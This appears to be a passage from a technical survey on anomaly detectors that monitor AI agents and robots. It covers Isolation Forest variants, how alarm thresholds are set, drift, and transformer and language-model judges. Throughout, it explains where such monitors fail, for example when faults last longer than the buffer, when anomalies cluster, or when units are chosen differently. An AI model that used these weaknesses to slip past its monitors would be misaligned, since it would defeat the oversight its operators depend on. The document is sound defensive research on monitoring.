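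Small subsamples also reduce the computation the method needs. With the default settings, each of the 256 rows in a tree passes through at most 8 splits, so building 100 trees takes at most about 200,000 comparisons, however large the training set is. A fully grown tree with 256 distinct rows has 511 nodes, so the whole forest has about 51,000. Scoring a new row takes at most 800 comparisons. A robot arm that produces 500 rows a second therefore needs at most 400,000 comparisons a second, which an ordinary processor can easily handle.

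### Scoring a live stream

The simplest way to monitor a live system is to build the forest once from past behaviour and then score new rows as they arrive. What each row contains determines how soon the forest can raise an alarm. A forest trained on gaps between tool calls can score each gap as soon as it ends, but one trained on summaries of complete runs can't score a run until the agent has finished, when any damage may already be done.

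A fixed forest also becomes outdated. When a robot starts a new job or an agent switches to a new language model, much of its ordinary behaviour may look unusual. This kind of change in the data is called concept drift. Cao and colleagues describe a common procedure in which a separate test monitors the stream for drift and triggers a model update. One method, iForestASD, keeps a buffer of recent observations and updates the forest whenever the share of anomalies in the buffer exceeds a set limit. This rule can't distinguish a harmless change from a sudden increase in faults. If many agents began to loop at once, the rise in anomalies could trigger an update on data full of loops.

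*Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) explains that a short buffer may hold too little data to build a good model, while a long one gives old and possibly irrelevant data the same weight as recent data. According to this survey, Ding and Fei, who developed the buffer method, found that using one fixed length for different datasets gave poor results.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest* (Ting, 2010) reported on Half-Space Trees, an early extension of the method for data streams, which counts how many observations fall in each region of the data. Ting's team identified three types of change in a stream and found that only one required updating the model. Updating it after the other two made detection less accurate.

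Rebuilding the forest is also slow when data arrives quickly. *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams* (2025) uses an online version of Isolation Forest that adjusts its trees with every observation. Each node of a tree covers a region and counts the recent observations inside it. A new observation raises the counts along its path, and the oldest one lowers the counts along its path as it leaves the buffer. A node splits at a random value of a random column when its count exceeds a limit, which rises with depth. When the counts fall too low, the tree merges the nodes back together.

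The score has almost the same form as before, s = 2^(−E(D)/log₂(ω/η)). E(D) is the average depth of the leaf that an observation reaches, ω is the number of observations in the buffer, and η is a constant that adjusts the typical depth. For example, if ω is 2,048 and η is 32, the typical depth is log₂ 64 = 6, and an observation with an average depth of 3 scores 0.71. Continuous updating lets the forest follow gradual changes without a separate test for drift. However, a fault that lasts longer than the buffer will eventually look normal.

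### Turning scores into alarms

In scikit-learn, the contamination setting determines the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. If a user sets it to a number, which can be at most 0.5, the software places the threshold so that this share of the training rows scores above it. With "auto", the default since version 0.22, the threshold is 0.5 whatever the data. The earlier default of 0.1 flagged a tenth of the training data. scikit-learn also reverses the sign of the scores.

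With the five gaps, a contamination of 0.2 flags only the 10-second gap. A contamination of 0.4 also flags the 1-second gap, and so does "auto", because that gap's score of 0.51 is just above the 0.5 threshold. These settings change only the threshold, so the trees and scores stay the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 20 unsafe ones, a contamination of 0.05 would flag 50 runs if the forest were trained on those runs. Even if all 20 unsafe runs had the highest scores, precision would be only 0.40. A contamination of 0.01 would flag 10 runs and miss at least half of the unsafe ones.

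The contamination setting is the assumed share of anomalies in the data, but the operator of an unsupervised detector rarely knows the true share. A numeric value also produces alarms when nothing is wrong, since a contamination of 0.01 flags about 100 of 10,000 training runs even if all of them are normal. Some researchers choose a value based on a general belief about how rare anomalies are. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of ship movements, used 0.001 because abnormal vessel behaviour is fairly rare. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) could not justify any single value, so it reported results for five, from 0.01 to 0.20.

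Other studies use labels to choose the value. *Evaluating Temporal and Structural Anomaly Detection Paradigms for DDoS Traffic* (2026), which looked for attacks that flood a network with traffic, based the value on the true share of attacks in each dataset, within limits of 0.01 and 0.35. The paper acknowledges that this is impossible in a live system, where the share is unknown. Results obtained this way are likely to be better than an operator would get.

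Past incidents can provide a more realistic guide. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) plotted the share of known malicious events that an Isolation Forest caught against the share of all events it flagged. Flagging 20% of events caught all the malicious ones, while flagging 2.5% or less caught 40%. An operator can use such a curve to choose a setting based on how many alarms staff have time to check, although the curve may not hold for new kinds of misuse.

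A value that suits one system may fail badly on another. *CRAFTIIF* (2026), an Isolation Forest method for time series, was tested on a benchmark whose datasets contain between 0.1% and 69.2% anomalies. The highest rate exceeds the maximum scikit-learn allows. *CRAFTIIF* therefore sets its thresholds from the distribution of scores in the test data, without labels. If the scores form two clearly separate clusters, it places the threshold between them. This works for analysing a finished recording, but a live monitor has to raise or withhold each alarm before later scores exist.

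## What Isolation Forest misses and how its variants respond

Adjusting the threshold helps only if anomalies score higher than normal rows. Isolation Forest sometimes scores them lower, and most of the known causes involve its random, single-column cuts. Researchers have proposed many variants that cut differently, but most of them fix one fault and introduce another.

### False bands and ghost clusters

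In two-dimensional data, every cut in a standard isolation tree is a vertical or horizontal line. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) showed in *Extended Isolation Forest* how this distorts the scores. They trained a forest on a round cloud of points centred on (0, 0). The scores should have risen evenly in every direction, but bands of low scores stretched out from the cloud horizontally and vertically. A point near (4, 0) lies in one of these bands and takes many more cuts to isolate than a point near (3, 3), although the two are almost equally far from the centre.

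When the data has two clusters, the bands of low anomaly scores around them cross. Hariri and colleagues placed one cluster at (0, 10) and another at (10, 0), and the forest also gave low scores to the empty areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10), which they call "ghost" clusters. If the first number is a car's speed and the second is how sharply it steers, one real cluster is slow manoeuvring in car parks and the other is fast, nearly straight driving on motorways. The ghost cluster at (10, 10) is sharp steering at motorway speed, which a safety monitor should flag.

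The ghost appears because no cut uses speed and steering together. Suppose the first cut separates the clusters by speed. A row at (10, 10) joins the motorway rows, whose steering values are all close to 0. Later cuts on steering fall within that narrow range, so the row always stays with the motorway row that has the sharpest steering. Later cuts on speed don't isolate it either, because its speed is typical. Its path is therefore about as long as that of an ordinary row at the edge of the motorway cluster.

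Extended Isolation Forest replaces these cuts with sloping ones. For each cut, it draws a random direction n and a random point p within the range of the group's data. Rows x with (x − p)·n ≤ 0 go to one side, and the rest go to the other. This removes the ghosts from the score maps without appreciably increasing computing time.

To measure the gain, Hariri and colleagues trained both forests on 2,000 points and then added 200 anomalies. On the two-cluster data, AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.999. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all levels of recall, rose from 0.303 to 0.997. A random ranking would get an AUPRC of about 0.09. The gains on real data were smaller. AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.778 on a satellite dataset and from 0.859 to 0.862 on a mammography dataset. Sloping cuts are still straight, which limits them on curved patterns. For points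 scattered along a wave, AUPRC rose only from 0.430 to 0.504.

### Anomalies between normal groups

A robot's gripper is normally either wide open or closed around a can. If it stops halfway, it may be holding the can by the rim. A halfway reading is unusual, but it lies in the middle of the range, where Isolation Forest is least sensitive. Isolating a central value takes cuts on both sides, rather than the one side needed at the end of the range, and the extra cuts lengthen its path and lower its anomaly score.

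Zheng and colleagues compared the forest with a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a point by its average distance to the k closest points. Under their exact formula for one column of data, if 50 normal values lie one unit apart on each side of a single central anomaly, the forest gives the anomaly the shortest path only when it is at least about 11 units from the nearest normal value on either side. With 200 normal values on each side, the distance must be at least about 21 units. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 5 needs only a little over 2 units in both cases.

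In general, they proved that the distance the forest needs grows in proportion to √(n₀κ), where n₀ is the number of normal values and κ is the largest spacing between neighbouring normal values divided by the smallest. For the nearest-neighbour detector, the distance depends on k and on how uneven the spacings are, but not on n₀. These results assume that every tree uses all the rows. Small subsamples should therefore make central anomalies easier to find.

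Nearest-neighbour detectors also have a serious weakness, because their results depend on the choice of k. If k is smaller than the number of anomalies in a tight cluster, every anomaly has enough close neighbours to look normal. Szalai and Horváth tested this on synthetic data with one such cluster. The nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.002, meaning it ranked almost every anomaly below almost every normal point. Isolation Forest reached 0.956 on the same data.

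Sloping cuts help when an anomaly lies between two clusters in a table with several columns, and Hariri and colleagues' score maps show higher scores there. Sloping cuts help less when normal data completely surround the anomalies. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with anomalies inside a ring of normal points, which no single straight cut can separate from the ring. Its method passes the data through 50 untrained neural networks with random weights. Each network produces a new table, in which a straight cut corresponds to a curved cut through the original. The method builds six trees on each new table and scores each row using both the number of cuts and the row's distance from each one. Anomalies inside the ring may end up at the edge of some of the new tables, which is enough to raise their average score. However, each new column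 mixes many original signals, so a short path no longer shows an operator which signal was unusual.

### Irrelevant columns

Isolation Forest picks columns at random, whether or not they are useful. *Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection On Streams* (Guha, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes a case where this makes it fail. The data had two clusters of 1,000 points, centred on −5 and 5 in the first column, and ten anomalies near 0. The other columns contained only slight random noise. With two columns, the forest separated the anomalies easily. With 30, only about one cut in 30 near the top of a tree used the first column, and the other cuts mostly isolated points with slightly unusual noise. In ten trials, between 48 and 430 points scored at least as high as the top-ranked anomaly.

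Agent data can easily have this many columns. A table of averaged step embeddings has hundreds, and a fault may affect only a few of them.

The random cut forest that Guha and colleagues propose chooses each column with a probability proportional to its range. In their example, the informative column spans about 10 units and each noise column about 0.07, so the first cut uses the informative column about 83% of the time, compared with 3% in a standard forest. The method also suits live streams because it can add or delete a row without rebuilding the tree, and the updated tree has the same distribution as one built from scratch. However, in tests by Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder in *PIDForest*, it had a lower AUROC than Isolation Forest on 9 of 12 real datasets, including all four time series.

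Gopalan and colleagues' PIDForest divides the data into boxes and gives higher anomaly scores to rows in sparser boxes. A box's sparsity is its volume divided by the number of rows inside. At each step, PIDForest chooses the column and cut points that make sparsity vary most between the new boxes, so it rarely cuts a column of evenly spread noise. When Gopalan and colleagues added 50 columns of random noise to two datasets with six columns each, performance on the mammography data fell by 15% for Isolation Forest and 2% for PIDForest. On the thyroid data, it fell by 20% for Isolation Forest and 13% for PIDForest.

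No variant can identify which columns matter for safety. A random cut forest chooses columns by their range, and PIDForest by how uneven their density is, but either can be misleading. For example, a robotaxi's record might include speed, ranging from 0 to 70 mph, and a flag of 0 or 1 showing whether a school bus has its stop arm out. A random cut forest would be about 70 times as likely to choose speed as the flag for its first cut, although the flag determines whether driving on is legal.

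### Masking and swamping

Masking, in which clustered anomalies make one another harder to detect, worsens as the cluster grows. Zheng and colleagues found that, without subsampling, the distance from the normal data needed to detect the whole cluster grows with the square of the number of anomalies in it, so doubling the cluster's size roughly quadruples that distance.

Swamping is the opposite problem, in which the detector flags normal points because they lie close to anomalies. Suppose a slow but harmless web page adds a 7-second gap to the agent's gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 seconds between tool calls. By the exact formula, the 7-second gap scores 0.54, just high enough to raise an alarm under scikit-learn's "auto" setting. It also lowers the score of the real anomaly, the 10-second gap, from 0.69 to 0.64.

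In *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Ting and Zhou explain that the original remedy for both problems was to build each tree from a small subsample. How well this works depends on the sample size. Gopalan and colleagues built a dataset of 970 varied rows and 30 identical anomalies. Isolation Forest found the anomalies when the samples were small, but they became hard to isolate as the samples grew. PIDForest found them at every sample size tested, because it looks for sparse regions at all scales.

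Smaller samples can also discard useful structure. Szalai and Horváth varied the number of rows per tree in RIFT, their own detector. Switching from one tree built on all the data to 100 trees built on four rows each raised AUROC from 0.836 to 0.914 on mammography data with many near-identical anomalies, but lowered it from 0.692 to 0.611 on satellite data.

Another approach is to choose the cuts more carefully. *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2010) generates sloping cuts from random columns and coefficients, and selects those that separate the data well. A selected cut is more likely than a purely random one to pass through the empty space around an anomalous cluster. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) compares several rules for guiding the choice of column or cut point. Some made clustered anomalies significantly easier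 to find, but they helped only with certain kinds of anomaly.

Guha and colleagues changed the score instead. They measure how much removing a group of similar points changes the rest of the tree. Suppose a tree holds 256 runs, three of which are stuck in the same loop, and the first cut separates these three from the other 253. Removing one stuck run changes the depth of at most two others. Removing all three makes the first cut unnecessary, so the remaining 253 runs each move up one level. Dividing by the three removed runs gives each of them a score of about 84. The method looks for the group that gives the highest score per point, so near-copies no longer keep one another's scores low.

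All these remedies assume that anomalies are rare. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of anomalies in the training data from 0% to 10%, AUROC generally fell for every type of detector they tested, although Deep Isolation Forest held up better than most. If half of an agent's runs get stuck in a loop, the unlabelled data don't show whether looping or finishing is the fault.

### How much the variants gain on real data

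Xu and colleagues compared several forests of 300 trees each on ten real datasets. PIDForest and Extended Isolation Forest ran out of memory on one dataset with 139,352 columns. The table averages the results over the other nine.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.829 | 0.119 |
| PIDForest | 0.857 | 0.123 |
| Extended Isolation Forest | 0.888 | 0.219 |
| Deep Isolation Forest | 0.926 | 0.338 |

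Rankings of these variants depend heavily on which datasets researchers choose. Deep Isolation Forest has a clear lead, but four of the nine datasets come from the same collection of network attacks, where its advantage was especially large. On credit card fraud, its AUPRC was 0.387, barely above Extended Isolation Forest's 0.378. PIDForest hardly improved on the standard forest's mean AUPRC, although it came first or joint first on 6 of 12 datasets in its developers' tests.

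RIFT removes most of the randomness. It connects all the rows with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that joins them all. It scores each row by adding up how large the links appear from that row, and a low total means the row is isolated. The links can run in any direction, so RIFT avoids the bands and ghosts. For large datasets, it averages over many small trees.

On ADBench, a large collection of labelled datasets, this averaged version was about as accurate overall as Isolation Forest, with a mean AUROC of 0.7634 compared with 0.7632. Its results were more consistent when Szalai and Horváth repeated the tests with different random seeds. Its AUROC typically varied by 0.14%, compared with 2.1% for Isolation Forest. But it was 2 to 4 times slower on datasets with few columns and 10 to 30 times slower on some with many.

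### Why the units matter

Switching a column from seconds to milliseconds doesn't affect the standard forest, but it does affect several variants. A random cut forest chooses columns by their range, so a column whose range grows 1,000-fold gets most of the cuts. A sloping cut adds several columns together, and the one with the largest numbers tends to dominate the sum. Hariri and colleagues suggest combining fewer columns in each cut when the columns' ranges differ widely. RIFT relies on distances, so its developers first rescale each column using that column's median and typical deviation.

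Gopalan and colleagues tested this sensitivity by making irrelevant noise columns five times as wide. PIDForest's performance barely changed, because it measures each box as a share of the total volume. Methods that had previously performed well despite the noise, including random cut forests and nearest neighbours, did significantly worse.

Even the standard forest depends on how a quantity is expressed. The five gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 seconds could also appear in the table as rates of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.1 calls per second. The information is the same, but Zheng and colleagues' formula gives different expected depths.

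| Gap between tool calls | Expected depth, in seconds | Expected depth, as a rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.50 | 1.53 |
| 2 seconds | 3.25 | 2.71 |
| 3 seconds | 3.36 | 3.39 |
| 4 seconds | 2.83 | 3.33 |
| 10 seconds | 1.38 | 2.33 |

When the gaps are measured in seconds, the 10-second gap is the easiest to isolate, with a score of 0.69. Converting the gaps to rates lowers that score to 0.53 and makes the 1-second gap the easiest to isolate, at 0.66. This happens because taking the reciprocal shrinks the differences between long gaps and stretches those between short ones. The space between 4 and 10 seconds takes up 67% of the range in seconds but only 17% as a rate, while the space between 1 and 2 seconds grows from 11% to 56%.

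The choice of feature partly determines which behaviour the detector treats as anomalous. Measuring an agent's timing in seconds makes a stalled agent stand out, while measuring it as a rate makes an unusually fast agent stand out. Both choices are valid, since either behaviour could be a sign of trouble.

None of the variants removes this dependence. With a single column, sloping cuts are the same as ordinary ones, and RIFT reproduces the formula exactly, so both make the same switch. PIDForest also switches, because the emptiest interval is next to the 10-second gap when the data is in seconds and next to the 1-second gap when it is converted to rates.

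Taking logarithms solves this problem, because the logarithm of a rate is minus the logarithm of the gap, and reversing a column doesn't affect the forest. The expected depths are then 1.79 for the 10-second gap and 1.97 for the 1-second gap. But using logarithms is still a choice about which differences matter. Replacing the values with their ranks would make any order-preserving change of units irrelevant, but it would discard the distances that isolation depends on. The five gaps would become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the 1-second and 10-second gaps would tie at an expected depth of 2.08.

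## How transformer detectors score a sequence

Isolation Forest compares one row of a table with other rows, so it can use the order of events only if the columns record it. A transformer takes the whole sequence as input and represents each event in terms of the events around it. The anomaly score can come from how badly the transformer reconstructs the sequence or predicts its events, or from which events it relates to one another. Developers can also give the sequence to a large pretrained model, such as a language model that is asked whether the run looks normal.

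### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper on machine translation, introduced the transformer. Many earlier translation systems used recurrent networks, in which information from an early event must persist through many updates to affect a late one. A transformer uses an operation called attention to connect every pair of events directly.

The network first represents each event as an embedding. It multiplies this by three learned matrices to get three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The better one event's query matches another event's key, the more of the other event's value goes into the first event's new representation. With the queries, keys and values of all the events stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the calculation is

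Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where d is the length of each key. Softmax exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a coding agent opens a file, edits it and runs the tests, and d is 4. Multiplying the query for "test" with each of the three keys gives (invented) results of 2 for "open", 4 for "edit" and 0 for "test". Dividing by √4 gives 1, 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the value for "edit" is 1 and the other values are 0, the output for "test" is 0.67. If the agent had run the tests without editing anything, the output would have been 0. The same event therefore gets a different representation depending on what else happened, and later parts of the network can use the difference.

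Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one event when d is large, which would make training difficult.

The attention formula ignores order, so "open, edit, test" and "edit, open, test" would give the same output for "test". To fix this, the network adds a different pattern of numbers, called a position encoding, to the embedding at each place in the sequence. A transformer has several layers, each of which runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices. A model that predicts later events uses a mask to set the attention weights of those events to zero, so that it cannot copy the answer.

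### Rebuilding a window

The detector in *TranAD* scores sensor data by reconstruction error, like the autoencoders described earlier. Its input is a window of the 10 latest readings from every signal, plus the recording up to that moment. One encoder processes the recording, and another processes the window and uses attention to draw on the encoded recording. Two decoders then try to rebuild the window.

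Reconstruction networks often miss small deviations, because they rebuild a slightly abnormal window almost as well as a normal one. TranAD tries to magnify these deviations by processing each window twice. Decoder 1 first produces a rebuilt window O₁. The differences between O₁ and the real window W go back into the encoder as a "focus score", which marks where the first attempt was poor. Decoder 2 then produces another version, Ô₂. The anomaly score averages the two errors:

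s = ½‖O₁ − W‖ + ½‖Ô₂ − W‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. For example, suppose the last reading in a window is 0.9, and the network rebuilds it as 0.7 on the first pass and 0.5 on the second. If the other readings match exactly, the errors are 0.2 and 0.4, and the score is 0.3.

The second error tends to be larger because of how the decoders are trained. Both first learn to rebuild the training windows. Training then gradually shifts to opposing objectives, with decoder 2 trained to increase the second-pass error and decoder 1 trained to reduce it. Decoder 1 can reduce it by rebuilding the window so accurately that the focus score is close to zero, which is easier for familiar windows than for unfamiliar ones. After n rounds of training, ordinary reconstruction has a weight of ε⁻ⁿ in the loss, where ε is slightly above 1, and the opposing objectives have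 the remaining weight. With ε = 1.05, the two weights would be about equal after 14 rounds.

TranAD calculates a separate score for each signal and raises an alarm if any score exceeds its threshold. It sets the thresholds by fitting a statistical distribution to the highest scores and estimating the level that only very rare scores would exceed. Separate scores help an operator find the faulty sensor, but every extra signal adds another chance of a false alarm.

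### Using the attention weights as evidence

*Anomaly Transformer* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the attention weights themselves to detect anomalies. In a repetitive stream, a normal reading resembles many others throughout the window, so its attention can spread widely. An anomaly is rare and usually most resembles the readings just before and after it, so its attention should concentrate on those.

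The input is a window of 100 readings. For each reading i, the network computes two sets of weights over the window. The series-association S consists of the ordinary attention weights. The prior-association P is a bell curve centred on i, with weights proportional to exp(−|j − i|²/2σᵢ²) for each reading j, rescaled to add up to 1. The network learns the width σᵢ. The association discrepancy measures how much the two differ:

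D = KL(P‖S) + KL(S‖P), where KL(P‖S) = Σ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ/Sⱼ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of weights are identical. The detector averages D over the network's layers.

Anomalies have a smaller discrepancy, D, than normal readings. For the middle reading in a window of five, with σ = 1, the bell curve gives weights of 0.054, 0.244, 0.403, 0.244 and 0.054. If the reading is normal and its attention spreads evenly, with a weight of 0.2 everywhere, D is 0.54. If it is an anomaly with attention weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05, D is about 0.001.

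Training widens this gap in two alternating phases. The minimise phase fits the bell curves to the attention weights. The maximise phase holds the curves fixed and pushes the attention weights away from them, towards more distant readings, while still penalising poor reconstruction. Distant readings help to rebuild a normal reading, so the network can shift attention to them. An anomaly has few distant counterparts, so either its attention stays nearby or it is reconstructed poorly. Two phases are needed because maximising the gap directly would shrink the bell curves to narrow spikes and make the comparison meaningless.

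The final score multiplies each reading's squared reconstruction error by a weight, softmax(−D), calculated across the window. If the other four readings in the example each have a discrepancy of 0.54, their weights are about 0.18 and the anomaly's is 0.30. With equal reconstruction errors, the anomaly would score 1.7 times as high as each of the others. *POST* (2026), which describes a later detector, explains that either a higher reconstruction error or a lower discrepancy can flag an anomaly. But because the score is a product, a reading that the network rebuilds perfectly scores zero whatever its attention weights are.

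Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that a fixed share of the validation data, between 0.1% and 1%, would count as anomalous, much like the contamination setting for Isolation Forest. They used windows of 100 readings for every dataset, which may not suit every machine. For a robot arm logged 500 times a second, such a window lasts 0.2 seconds and cannot contain a repeat of the task.

### Predicting missing events

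For logs, a detector can hide an event and check whether the model can predict it. LogBERT (Guo, Yuan and Wu, 2021) adapts BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Its input is a sequence of log keys, the message templates described earlier. During training, LogBERT hides a random share of the keys and learns to predict them from the keys on both sides. A second part of the loss pulls the representations of normal sequences towards a common centre, but the detection rule uses only the predictions.

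To test a new sequence, LogBERT again hides some keys at random and gives every possible key a probability at each hidden position. A hidden key counts as anomalous if it is not among the g most probable keys for its position, and the sequence counts as anomalous if it contains more than r anomalous keys. Guo and colleagues tuned g and r on a small validation set.

Suppose an agent searches a calendar, reads an entry, takes an action that is hidden from the model, and sends an invitation. The model gives "create event" a probability of 0.80 for the hidden action, "read entry" 0.15, and every other action far less. With g = 2, only the two most probable actions pass, so creating an event would pass but deleting one would not. Because the rule uses rank rather than probability, if ten actions were equally likely, eight would fail even though each had a probability of 0.1. A single bad event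 can also go undetected if the software happens not to hide it.

A model that uses the events on both sides of a gap has more information, but it has to wait for the later events. A model that predicts the next event can check each one as soon as it happens. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025), a study of logs from car control units, predicts the last item in a sliding window from the items before it. It flags the item if it is not among the k most likely candidates, or if the model gave it too low a probability.

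### From surprisals to a score for the run

Probabilities allow a graded score. The surprisal of an event is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose an agent makes four tool calls:

| Tool call | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The run with the strange third call has a mean surprisal of 1.37 and a maximum of 3.91. In a routine run where the agent chooses among four equally likely calls at every step, each surprisal is 1.39, so the mean and maximum are also 1.39. The routine run therefore scores as slightly more unusual than the strange one on the mean, but much less unusual on the maximum.

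The maximum has the opposite weakness, because long runs have more chances to contain a rare but harmless call. If 1 normal call in 100 has a surprisal of at least 3.91, and the calls are independent, 4% of normal four-call runs contain at least one such call, compared with 33% of normal 40-call runs. A threshold that works for short runs would therefore produce many false alarms on long ones.

*X-SPUR* (2026), a detector for attacks on the network inside a car, averages only the highest 3% or 5% of the surprisals in a window, because many attacks change just a few fields in a message. For a run of 40 calls, the top 5% would be the two most surprising calls.

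Some detectors still score a sequence by its mean surprisal. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on simulated records of harmless employees and scores each employee's day this way. The records include calendar details and simulated personality traits as well as actions, so an unusual profile can also raise the score.

*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) scores log entries by perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean surprisal. The four-call run has a perplexity of 3.93, about what it would be if the model had given each call a probability of one in four. Perplexity ranks runs in the same order as mean surprisal, so it has the same weakness.

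A surprisal also doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. A call with a probability of 0.02 is strange if another call has a probability of 0.98, but ordinary if it is one of 50 equally likely calls. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) addresses this by calculating the total probability of all outcomes that are at least as unlikely as the one observed. That total is 0.02 in the first case and 1 in the second.

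A model can score what tools return as well as what the agent does. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) calculates two surprisals for each tool response, one given only the tool's expected format and one given the whole run so far. For example, a reply that gives a delivery address in Leeds fits the format, but it is surprising if the customer has just changed the address to York. Partly because uncertainty drifts as a conversation gets longer, the study compares each value with the value at the same step of an undisturbed run of the same task, but a live monitor has no such run.

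### Accumulating evidence from sensors

Sensor readings are continuous, so a detector cannot list candidate values as LogBERT does. *Reward Once, Penalize Once* (Doshi, Abudalou and Yilmaz, 2022) presents TiSAT, a transformer that learns to predict sensor readings from a window of 100 readings. It scores each new output by its distance from the nearest outputs in a stored set of normal data.

A single large distance may be noise, so TiSAT adds up evidence over time:

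Dₜ = dₜᵐ − d_αᵐ and sₜ = max(sₜ₋₁ + Dₜ, 0).

Here dₜ is the distance at time t, m is the number of values in the transformer's output, and d_α is a baseline that only a small share of normal distances, such as 5%, exceed. The total starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it passes a threshold h. With m = 1, a baseline of 2 and distances of 1, 3, 4, 1, 5 and 5, the totals are 0, 1, 3, 2, 5 and 8. A threshold of 6 produces an alarm at the sixth reading, while a single distance of 5 would add only 3. Accumulating distances this way can delay an alarm, which could matter if a robot is about to hit someone.

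Doshi and colleagues also derive a way to choose the threshold h. The false-alarm rate is at most e^(−ω₀h), where ω₀ comes from the training data, so an operator who can tolerate a rate F can set h = −ln(F)/ω₀. If ω₀ were 1.5, limiting false alarms to one in 10,000 readings would require a threshold of about 6.1. The proof requires a very large training set and assumes that the evidence from normal readings is independent over time. Independence is doubtful for a machine whose successive readings are similar, although they report that false alarms on three datasets were consistent with the bound.

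TiSAT also reduces the computation that attention needs. Standard attention compares every pair of readings, so doubling the length L of a window quadruples the work. TiSAT does the full calculation only for the queries whose weights are most uneven, so the work grows as L log L instead of L².

### Pretrained models for sensor data

Developers can avoid training a transformer for each machine by using one already trained on many other recordings. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes several such models. Chronos rounds readings to a fixed set of values and predicts them as a language model predicts words. TimesFM was trained on about 100 billion data points. For both, the anomaly score is how far new data differs from the forecast. MOMENT was trained to fill in hidden parts of a series, and its score is the reconstruction error.

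Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested TimesFM on 51 signals from a water treatment plant without further training. The model received the last 100 readings of each signal and forecast the next 32, and the anomaly score was the sum of the forecast errors across all signals. The score jumped at the start and end of an anomaly but was close to zero in between. Once all 100 readings came from the anomaly, TimesFM predicted the abnormal behaviour as accurately as the normal behaviour.

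Uray and colleagues report an F1 close to zero for this method, even with the threshold tuned on the test data. This is puzzling because about 12% of the test readings are anomalous, so flagging every reading would give an F1 of about 0.21. They also ran an Isolation Forest on the model's embeddings, which reached 0.48. A much simpler method, which fits one fixed set of linear patterns to normal data, reached 0.83, probably because its definition of normal does not shift during a long fault. They tested only one pretrained model on one plant, and they note that another study got strong results with Chronos embeddings.

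Lan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection*, trained a transformer called TimeRCD to output anomaly scores directly. TimeRCD also learns to rebuild hidden sections of a series during training, but it does not use reconstruction error for detection. It was trained on artificial series with labelled anomalies of more than 20 types. The same shape is normal in some of these series and anomalous in others. A spike, for example, is normal among other spikes but anomalous among square waves. This teaches the model to compare each part of a series with the rest of it, so it needs no training data from the machine it monitors. However, if a robot misbehaves throughout a recording, the model may treat the fault as normal because it is the dominant pattern.

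### Asking a language model for a verdict

A language model can also judge a run. It takes the text of the run and an instruction to check it, and returns a verdict, sometimes with the number of the faulty step. Ma and colleagues gave such detectors the raw text of agent runs, while other methods received tables of features, embeddings or graphs.

A judge that understands the task well enough can recognise a common mistake or accept a rare action that makes sense, because it does not have to rely on how often something happens. In *TrajAD*, general-purpose models struggled to tell faulty runs from normal ones, and a model built for the purpose did better. *TrajAD* checks a run periodically and stops the agent before its next step if it detects a fault.

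Language-model judges are slower than small detectors. Advani cites delays of 556 to 734 milliseconds for the judges, compared with 32 milliseconds for Trajectory Guard, and considers the judges unsuitable for real-time use. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the system. Half a second may be acceptable before an agent sends an email, but a robot arm that logs 500 rows a second would produce about 280 to 370 rows during that delay.

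### Transformers and Isolation Forest compared

| | Isolation Forest | Transformer trained for one system | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Only if the columns record it | Built into the input | Built into the input |
| Context | Compares a row with the training rows | Compares an event with others in its sequence | Can also use general knowledge or a task description |
| Training data | 256 rows per tree by default, without labels | Often thousands of sequences, preferably normal | None from the monitored system, unless fine-tuned |
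| Computing cost | At most 800 comparisons per row | Often millions of operations per row | Usually the highest |

Engineers can give Isolation Forest some information about the order of readings by turning each window into one long row. A window of 10 readings from each of 51 signals becomes a row of 510 columns, but each cut still uses only one column. A transformer, by contrast, can learn that a reading is normal only in combination with an earlier one.

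The transformers generally need more normal training data than a forest does. Guo and colleagues trained LogBERT on about 5,000 normal sequences from each log, and the training sets in *TranAD* range from 1,600 rows to more than a million. Comparing the two methods' accuracy is also difficult. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, Guo and colleagues report an F1 of 0.97 for LogBERT and 0.03 for Isolation Forest, but Dietz and colleagues tuned a forest that did far better on logs from the same machine.

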